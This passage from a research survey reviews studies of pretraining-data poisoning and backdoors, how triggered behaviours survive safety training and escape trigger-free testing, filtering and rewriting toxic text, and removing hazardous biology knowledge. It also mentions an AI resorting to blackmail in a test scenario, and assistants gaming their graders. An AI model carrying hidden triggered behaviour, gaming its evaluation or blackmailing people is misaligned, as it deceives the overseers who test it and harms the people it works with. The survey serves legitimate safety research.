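The behaviour that disappeared was the one that safety training directly opposed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may also have disappeared because their models were too weak to learn it properly, as they often wrote incoherent text when the trigger was present. The planted preferences are the most relevant result for ordinary pretraining data, because they affected any user who asked about the subject. Post-training was unlikely to correct a model's views on printers or the lengths of rivers. However, the test questions concerned the same pairs of products and facts as the planted text, so this is evidence of lasting knowledge and preferences on specific subjects, not of a broad disposition.

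Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents even as the corpus grows. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest on half or double that amount, and planted a trigger that made them output gibberish. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

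The hidden-source formula helps to explain why the share mattered so little. If a trigger occurs only in planted documents, any prompt that contains it is far more likely under that source than under any other. The mixture weight then has practically no effect on the ideal prediction, just as it has none inside a long Python file. Whether the network learns the association therefore depends on how many examples it has seen. The share did matter for the invented biographies that Gu and colleagues mixed with web pages, but those contained millions of separate facts, while a backdoor needs only one simple rule.

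Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives realistic post-training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a similar planted behaviour, at a rate that depended on how the planted documents had been spread through training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, later followed a planted behaviour through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It survived all three stages, more strongly in the larger models. It rarely appeared before supervised fine-tuning had taught the models the task's format.

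### Why a rare trigger protects a behaviour

Training changes a model in response to its errors on the examples it sees. If those examples never contain the trigger, the model never makes the planted error, and nothing corrects it directly. A simplified model with two parameters shows the effect. Let the score for a bad response be

score = u + v × t

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the probability of the response is 1/(1 + e^−score). The change that an example makes to v is proportional to t. On every clean example t is zero, so v stays exactly where pretraining left it, and later training can change only u.

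| | u | v | Bad response without trigger | Bad response with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | −6 | 10 | 0.25% | 98% |
| After mild safety training | −8 | 10 | 0.03% | 88% |
| After strong safety training | −12 | 10 | 0.0006% | 12% |

A developer who tests the model without the trigger sees a rare behaviour become rarer, but no sign that it is still common when the trigger is present. Strong training against the behaviour in general can still suppress it even with the trigger present, although v never changes. Real networks share parameters between triggered and ordinary prompts, so clean training can also change the equivalent of v. This may be why Souly and colleagues saw a slow decline.

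Later training does not always remove behaviours planted after pretraining. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning reduced a planted behaviour from 100 per cent of triggered tests to between 7 and 20 per cent, and reinforcement learning did not consistently remove the rest. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, clean DPO switched off a behaviour planted during supervised fine-tuning. That behaviour concerned harmful requests and the DPO data taught harmlessness, so the later training opposed it directly even without the trigger.

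The survival of a triggered behaviour is therefore limited evidence about dispositions. It shows that a tiny part of the pretraining data can have an effect that lasts through post-training, so later stages do not overwrite everything. But the trigger protects the behaviour by keeping it out of ordinary situations. A general tendency towards honesty or deception would show in many ordinary conversations, where post-training has many chances to strengthen or weaken it. The closest parallel to a triggered behaviour is a tendency that matters only in situations the developer never thought to include in post-training, such as the scenario in which Claude 4 resorted to blackmail.

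### Clean data that strengthens a planted behaviour

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in fine-tuning where adding clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data. They told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, it answered 72 per cent of ordinary questions from "Michael" in German, and none of those from other users. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

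Their explanation is that the first dataset is ambiguous, because every example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the name, and either could account for the slight differences in the numbers. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, and the task is much more prominent than a single name, so the model learns to associate the differences with the task. An ordinary question doesn't involve lists, so the model's answer doesn't change. The clean examples contain the same task without the differences, so only the name can account for them.

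Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that a prompt with the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an L of 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76 per cent, while adding any number of unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves it at 3 per cent. The 76 per cent is close to the measured 72 per cent, but this doesn't test the model because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration.

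The model correctly reproduces several other results. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to zero, and so did removing the names. The model does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data, as happened with about 50,000 lists in a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b.

The effect also extended to broader behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the criterion used to grade it. Each example included an instruction that explicitly asked for this, which was meant to stop the habit from spreading to other prompts. After training, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, up from 4.3 per cent. When the model's own ordinary answers under a normal instruction made up 80 per cent of the examples, the figure rose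 to 15.7 per cent. Under the normal instruction it stayed at about 4.5 per cent, so a test without the special instruction would have missed the change.

Souly and colleagues found that even a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data made little difference to a planted behaviour. The two findings are compatible, because Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets always contained as many harmful requests without the trigger as with it. The model could already learn the contrast from these requests, so more clean data could add little.

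Clarke and colleagues used small models and did not test pretraining, where a corpus of trillions of tokens would usually supply some contrast. Their results are still a problem for any method that weights or filters documents one at a time, because a document's effect can depend on what else is in the corpus. The same mechanism could also weaken the effect of documents that a developer adds to teach good behaviour. If the well-behaved AI systems in those documents all share a name or format, and AI systems in the rest of the corpus behave worse, the model could learn to associate good behaviour with that name or format. A developer would have to test the model on prompts that contain neither to find out.

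## Toxic and unsafe text: removed, labelled, rewritten or kept

Developers often remove abuse, sexual content and instructions for crime from pretraining data, reasonably assuming that a model will generate less of what it wasn't trained on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for not-safe-for-work content and personal data, followed by safety-focused post-training. However, a model trained on data without threats may also fail to recognise them. Researchers have therefore compared removing toxic text with labelling it, rewriting it, and leaving it in and addressing its effects in post-training.

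### Labelling text instead of removing it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each. A classifier gave every sentence a score equal to minus the probability that it was toxic. They ran similar tests for personal information and badly formatted Python code.

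| Method | Treatment of text with a bad score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Training skips documents with a low average score and repeats the others to fill the token budget | Best or second-best scores, but the largest loss of general ability on two of the three tasks |
| Loss weighting | A factor of exp(R/β) multiplies each sentence's loss | Slightly better scores, with a significant loss of ability |
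| Unlikelihood | Training lowers the probability of each token in a bad sentence | Large improvement on toxicity, slight on code |
| Conditional training | A tag before each sentence marks it as good or bad, and the finished model writes after the good tag | Best overall trade-off, with ability usually close to that of ordinary training |

Models trained in the ordinary way wrote text with an average toxicity of 0.0141, on a scale from 0 to 1. Conditional training reduced this to 0.0011. Loss weighting, the method closest to changing mixture weights, was among the least effective. If β is 0.5, it gives a harmless sentence a weight of 1 and a certainly toxic sentence a weight of e^−2, or about 0.14, so the model still learns to imitate the toxic sentence, but more weakly.

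In theory, if a filter removed exactly the sentences that the classifier tags as bad, an ideal model of the filtered corpus would write the same text as an ideal model of the tagged corpus does after the good tag. The difference in ability must therefore come from how real networks learn. A network that trains on an abusive post about football can still learn grammar, names and facts about football from it, and use them under either tag. Korbak and colleagues likewise credit tagging with letting the model learn from the whole corpus. Their filter also judged whole documents, so it discarded harmless sentences along with toxic ones.

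The tagged model can still write toxic text. In the mixture that Wolf and colleagues analysed, the bad component would keep its full weight, and a single tag could select it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to tagging, especially for models whose parameters are public. When Korbak and colleagues used another model to search for prompts that caused bad output, the tagged and filtered models were much more resistant than ordinary ones, but their scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

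The experiments also tested whether tagging could start later in training. Some models trained in the ordinary way for the first half or nine-tenths of the tokens and on tagged text for the rest. For personal information, where lower scores are better, these models scored 0.0018 and 0.0023, compared with 0.0013 for tagging throughout. They also saw fewer tagged tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

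None of this shows that the cleaner output would last. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and found that the tagged models scored about as well as ordinary ones. But they did not check whether the fine-tuned models still wrote clean text.

### Adding toxic text so that post-training can remove toxicity

If toxic text teaches a model something useful, adding more of it might help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. The idea depends on how networks represent concepts. A network turns text into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A technique called steering pushes the numbers away from that direction while the model writes.

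Steering causes side effects when two concepts have similar directions. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other concept, so 0 means it is at right angles to all the others and 1 means it lies on the same line as at least one of them. If toxicity and a harmless concept have a cosine of 0.8, pushing one unit against toxicity also moves the harmless concept by 0.8.

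The first experiment used a tiny network with only four dimensions for twelve features, so the features had to overlap. Features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and adding examples of them reduced their entanglement towards the average. Filtering toxic text out of a corpus might likewise make toxicity a rare feature and leave it entangled with more common concepts.

To test this on language models, they trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset, on a scale of 0 to 100.

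| Later treatment | Clean text only | 10% of text from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic to begin with but less toxic after every treatment. A developer who tested only the base models would have chosen the one that was more toxic after treatment. The advantage was large for DPO and steering but less than 2 points for supervised fine-tuning.

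Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison should be between models with similar loss on that text. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had almost the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). Of these two, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but had no advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

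The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also limited. Li and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal numbers, to detect toxic text. Average accuracy was about one point higher in a model trained on 25 per cent 4chan text than in the clean model, and probes on more parts of the network were very accurate. But steering worked best at 10 per cent, so a clearer representation of toxicity can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also tested GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5 per cent of requests to the model with 10 per cent 4chan text and 46 per cent of those to the clean one. With only 200 requests, that gap could easily be due to chance.

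The experiment covers one trait in small models, and Li and colleagues did not train the detoxified models any further. Steering works only while someone applies it, so anyone who runs the model without it gets the more toxic of the two base models.

Wang and colleagues tried to teach a model to understand toxic text without teaching it to produce it. They replaced about 5 per cent of the last 4 billion pretraining tokens of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They set the loss on the toxic sentences to zero but kept those sentences as context for predicting the harmless sentences that followed. Filtering also gives toxic sentences a weight of zero, but it removes them from the context.

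Probes distinguished toxic from harmless comments better in this model than in one trained on the same documents in the ordinary way, and this model's output did not become more toxic. Training only on the harmless sentences from Reddit did not produce the same improvement. The pattern held after supervised fine-tuning on 150,000 instructions. Recognising toxic text and producing it are therefore at least partly separable, and filtering risks weakening a model's ability to recognise it.

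### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on data that included harmful web pages rewritten to explain what was wrong with them. They scored pages for potential harm from 0 (safe) to 5, then used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite the harmful ones. Pages with scores from 1 to 3 became explanations that kept the facts and added context. For example, the bare caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. Llama then turned these dialogues into articles, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.

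They also inserted a special marker only in unsafe text, at random points. As the model writes, a decoding method called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations, checks how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely.

Maini and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. For base models, they used the openings of harmful texts instead of requests. The standard base model completed 44 per cent of them and the safety-pretrained one 11 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning that included refusals, both rates were close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish the models. They then applied benign fine-tuning, training the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety.

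| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the marker | about 8% |

Training on a few thousand arithmetic problems undid much of the standard model's safety training, and the size of this effect depended on the pretraining data. This is a real example of the hidden difference illustrated earlier with invented honesty scores. When the marker was added only during fine-tuning, attacks still succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, so the marker's benefit also depended on pretraining.

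The table is weaker evidence about why the data helped, because each row adds more text about safety and no control model received the same amount of neutral synthetic text. Some of the improvement may come from imitating the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, which had already had safety training. The refusal dialogues also closely resemble the test, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The articles are more informative because they have a quite different format and still lowered attack success by another 5 points, though they were derived from the refusal dialogues.

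The finding that filtering made the model less safe rests on a 5-point difference between two models, and Maini and colleagues give no margin of error for it. The result suggests that filtering gave no protection here, even though the filter was strict, but it is too early to conclude that filtering does harm.

### When the safety text arrives

A developer could use this rewritten text from the start of pretraining or introduce it later. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested both options in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same data sources and model size and training on 600 billion tokens. Three models started the full set of interventions after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens and trained only on safe text until then. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout. The table shows which starting points gave the safest models. In ordinary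 decoding, the model picked each token at random from the ten most likely.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding. This result isn't independent evidence against filtering, because the comparison included no unfiltered model and the other three models all had refusals in their training data.

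Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general facts before safety text can have a deep effect. However, starting earlier also meant more safety text, since the interventions were in use for 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens depending on the start. Sam and colleagues argue that amount can't explain everything, because the models with the most safety text were not always the safest. But a moderate amount might work best, as it did with 4chan text. To separate the effects of timing and amount, they would need to vary the starting point while keeping the amount of safety text the same.

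The probe results help explain why the best start depended on the decoding method. Earlier starts made safe and unsafe text easier to tell apart in the network's final layer, especially when the data included the marker. SafeBeam uses that distinction directly, and it usually worked best with the earliest start. Under ordinary decoding, the model with the clearest distinction was not the safest. The ability to recognise harmful text changes a model's behaviour only if training or decoding uses it.

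All three schedules kept the safety text in the mixture until pretraining ended. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that this can matter a lot. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of training and trained copies of it on 500 million more, each on a different kind of text, including one on ordinary web pages and another on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All the copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals.

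After fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Lu and colleagues then trained both with DPO on general preference data, which lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. When they instead used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, the rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

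The order of the text made a larger difference. The two models in another pair were trained on the same web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. DPO reduced refusals by an average of about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first. Order would not affect an ideal mixture model, so these real networks clearly departed from the theory.

The protection shrank as pretraining grew, from 9.1 points when the safety text amounted to about 1 per cent of earlier training to 3.0 points at 0.1 per cent and 0.5 points at about 0.01 per cent. A developer who trains on trillions of tokens would therefore probably need billions of tokens of safety text at the end.

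The surviving effect was also fairly crude. It was a tendency to refuse, which is not the same as better judgement about harm. The safety copy refused more harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. Still, the effect doesn't look like simple copying of phrases, because text about norms and AI governance contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did but gave no consistent protection.

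### Changing an example's weight or its content

The most direct comparison of reweighting with rewriting concerns supervised fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) ranked the fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters using influence functions, which estimate how a tiny increase in one example's weight would change a chosen behaviour. They took 2.5 per cent of the examples from each end of the ranking and deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and replaced the answers.

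The main behaviour studied was abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Replacing the answers with abstentions made the models abstain more, and replacing them with confident answers made them abstain less. Deleting or doubling examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights did no better. These weak effects are surprising because influence functions are designed to predict what happens when an example's weight changes.

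They repeated the test for refusals in the 7-billion-parameter model. On one set of harmful prompts, the original model had a safety score of 0.792. Deleting or doubling examples gave scores from 0.763 to 0.793, whichever examples they chose. Rewriting the answers as refusals raised the score to as high as 0.880, and rewriting them as compliance lowered it to as low as 0.334. Rewriting the answers as compliance in a random 2.5 per cent of examples was enough to lower it to 0.346, so safety was much easier to damage than to improve. The gain in safety also came with more needless refusals, and the score on a test for these fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

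Rewriting changes the data more than reweighting does, because it adds a clear demonstration of the target behaviour, whereas doubling an example's weight only repeats the answer it already has. If none of the original answers contains an abstention, reweighting can't add one, which is the shared-support condition in practice.

Deletion may also fail because the behaviour came from an earlier stage. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a midtrained Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Deleting the 10 per cent of examples that seemed most responsible for a habit usually worked no better than deleting a random 10 per cent. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained the relevant words.

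Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that midtraining had already taught the model a set of assistant habits, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out together. Deletion worked somewhat better when they started from a model without midtraining, which fits this explanation.

Refusal was the exception, since deleting the examples most responsible for it made the model refuse less, and adding such examples to the coding data brought refusals back. Luo and colleagues may have seen little effect from deletion because they removed only 2.5 per cent of the data. A developer who wants to use deletion to remove habits the model learned in midtraining would have to start with the midtraining data.

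### When missing knowledge is the goal

Filtering worked well in the 2023 experiments and poorly in *Safety Pretraining* partly because the tests measured different things. Korbak and colleagues mostly measured how often a model wrote toxic sentences without being asked, and removing such sentences from the corpus makes them rarer in the output. *Safety Pretraining* tested harmful requests, which bring the dangerous subject into the conversation. The model's reply depends on whether it recognises the request as harmful and on what it has learned to do next. Filtering teaches the model neither of these, while a rewritten page can show the harmful material together with an appropriate response.

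Removing every bad example doesn't always prevent the behaviour, either. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators trained without unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. Fine-tuning on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe output in every version, including those trained on filtered data.

A developer who wants a model to behave well around harmful material therefore has good reason to keep some of it in pretraining, with context that explains the harm. *Alignment Pretraining* describes its results on text about AI as consistent with this view, although it says filtering especially harmful examples can still be useful. The argument for removal is much stronger when the knowledge is dangerous. If a model never learned a step in making a pathogen, it can't explain that step, so it doesn't need to recognise it as dangerous. In EleutherAI's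 *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models still knew less about such biology after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

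## Removing hazardous knowledge from the training data

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train the model further, and nobody can recall the copies. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo post-training safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether a model resists such tampering better if it never learned the hazardous material. They pretrained models of the same design on the same number of tokens, with and without a filter for that material, so they could attribute differences in what the models knew to the data.

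### Filtering one subject out of a corpus

As a substitute for dangerous knowledge, the researchers used specialist biology that is related to biological threats but does not itself enable them. A public multiple-choice test covers this material. The researchers built the filter in three steps.

1. A language model read 15,231 relevant papers and listed specialised terms. Further checks removed terms that are common in general biology and left 6,178.
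2. A text search flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents.
3. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the search flagged. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 5.0 per cent of documents instead of 9.4. Using the classifier in both stages would have added less than 1 per cent to the computation. In a test set that included ordinary web pages, the search caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. The researchers accepted this because they would rather remove too much than miss something.

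Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The table shows the results before any attack. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on the two biology tests.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered subject, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Filtered subject, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
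| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The second test is harder to pass by guesswork because the model is never shown the options side by side. The researchers count the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. In the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so the researchers discarded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly when given only the answer options. The filtered models' remaining multiple-choice scores may still partly reflect test-taking skill, because the same models scored close to chance on the second test.

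### What fine-tuning could and could not restore

For comparison, EleutherAI applied a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method scrambles the internal numbers that a network produces when it processes text about an unwanted subject, and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking suppressed the subject about as well as filtering did.

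The researchers then attacked all the models by fine-tuning them on relevant papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack much better than those with circuit breaking. EleutherAI reports a more than tenfold improvement over earlier post-training safeguards.

The difference between the two methods was even clearer after benign fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology soon made circuit breaking ineffective but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. Circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, so almost any change to the parameters could expose it again, whereas the filtered models had little knowledge to expose. *Safety Pretraining* found a similar weakness in refusals, which training on school arithmetic partly undid.

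Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filter largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore make up for much of what the filter removed. EleutherAI points out that the user could also search directly, so the model might add little in such cases.

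EleutherAI also tried synthetic insertion, hoping that false information would protect a model better than no information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the relevant papers with subtle errors in one version and glaring errors in another, then added these documents to the midtraining data. The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly during an attack, but they often raised the filtered models' initial scores. EleutherAI suspects that the documents familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helps in guessing answers. Claude also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors probably didn't form a coherent false account.

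### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole, even if only one paragraph concerns the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while preserving related subjects such as biology.

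Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Claude models described each feature and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, so it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this procedure on a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the labels and used that instead.

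They then tested two treatments. Loss masking sets the loss on medical tokens to zero but leaves them in the text as context, much as Wang and colleagues did with toxic sentences. Removal also sets the loss to zero, but it replaces each medical token with a marker so that the word never appears in the model's input. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model can still learn something about medical words because they remain in its input.

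Only about 23 per cent of the documents in the corpus contained no medical tokens. The document filter removed 18 per cent of documents, so at least 59 per cent of the original documents contained medical text and were kept. About half of the tokens in the removed documents were not medical. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could make predictions of medical text as bad as document filtering did, with less damage to predictions of biology text.

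The effect grew with scale. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute with token removal and about 1/30 with document filtering. The 7,000-fold ratio is best treated as a rough estimate, because it probably requires extending the curve beyond the trained models. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in a series like this one, so these models span only about a 900-fold range of compute.

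The loss on medical text could also exaggerate the effect, because loss masking acts on it directly. But the largest filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering made their free-form answers to health questions at least ten times less likely to be correct. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with token removal recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lung out of sunlight. Scores outside medicine and biology barely changed.

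In the smaller models, masking that began 40 per cent of the way through pretraining was about a tenth as effective as masking from the start. Filtering only the midtraining data would therefore probably achieve much less than filtering from the start of pretraining.

### Relearning and refusing

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce random internal numbers when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Separately, they trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer all others.

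| | Document filtering | Loss masking | Token removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed for full recovery, compared with RMU | 1.5 times | 3 times | 13 times |
| Result of refusal training | Refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones | Slightly fewer medical refusals than the unfiltered model | About twice as many medical refusals as the unfiltered model |

Document filtering was only slightly more durable than unlearning here, whereas EleutherAI found a difference of more than tenfold. The attacks and safeguards differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but how strict the filters were may matter more. EleutherAI removed every pretraining document that contained two suspicious terms, while Rathi and Radford's document filter left medical text in most of the corpus. A filter's durability probably depends heavily on how much it misses.

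The refusal result seems to contradict the finding that models need to see toxic text to recognise it. Rathi and Radford explain that a model without medical training can learn to refuse when it meets unfamiliar words, but toxic text mostly consists of familiar words in a harmful context, so a model can't recognise it that way. Tests on small models support this explanation. Filtered models could tell medical text from other text, but the token-filtered ones were much worse than an unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A token-filtered model can learn to refuse a whole subject, but it would have trouble refusing one part of medicine while helping with another.

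### Protein models and the price of recovery

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the financial cost of undoing a filter. Protein language models read sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to fill in hidden ones. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often publish the models' parameters, and some already remove data on viruses from the training data.

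The researchers pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 per cent of the sequences, and the mildest removed 0.1 per cent. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions of other proteins almost unchanged.

As in Rathi and Radford's experiment, the damage grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well predicted mutation effects correlated with laboratory results. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter but by only 0.071 with all viral proteins removed. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter. The filtered models still improved with size on viral proteins, but they missed most of the gain that the unfiltered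 models made.

However, fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The next table shows how much fine-tuning the most strictly filtered models needed to match unfiltered ones at filling in hidden amino acids, for the group of viral proteins that was slowest to recover. The costs assume $4 per hour for an H100, a widely used AI chip. The ranges reflect the gaps between tests, and the token counts are calculated from the reported compute.

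| Parameters | Computing (10^18 operations) | Cost | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

Larger models take more computing to restore, partly because each token requires more. They also needed more tokens, because they had more lost performance to recover. Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer, since larger models learn more from each token. The increase in tokens is clear between 150 and 650 million parameters. Between 650 million and 3 billion, the ranges overlap, so the increase in total computing there may come entirely from the computing per token. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so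 small differences could be due to chance.

A filtered model can apparently regain some of its lost ability from data that the filter would not have removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63 per cent of its gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting mutations in viral proteins, and 33 per cent on a second set of tests. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. EleutherAI saw no such recovery after training on Wikipedia articles, but those articles were unrelated to the missing subject, which made them an easier test of the filter than data on a neighbouring subject.

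### Why two studies disagree about scale

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute for full recovery, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens needed increased with size. Different pretraining budgets may explain much of this disagreement. Rathi and Radford trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model saw about 30 times as much text as their smallest. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text.

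Suppose recovery takes five times as many tokens in the largest model as in the smallest. In Rathi and Radford's design, the share would fall to one sixth of its value in the smallest model, because pretraining grew 30-fold. In Maiwald and colleagues' design, the share would rise fivefold. Both results would be correct, although a real difference between proteins and English text could also contribute to the difference between the studies' results.

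The difficulty for an attacker depends on the absolute amount of training, so a falling share does not by itself mean that larger models are easier to restore. A fair measure of durability should state the absolute amount of training required, the performance that counts as recovery, and the data available to the attacker. Such a measure is a practical version of counting how many opposing examples it takes to reverse a behaviour.

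### More resistant and still cheap to undo

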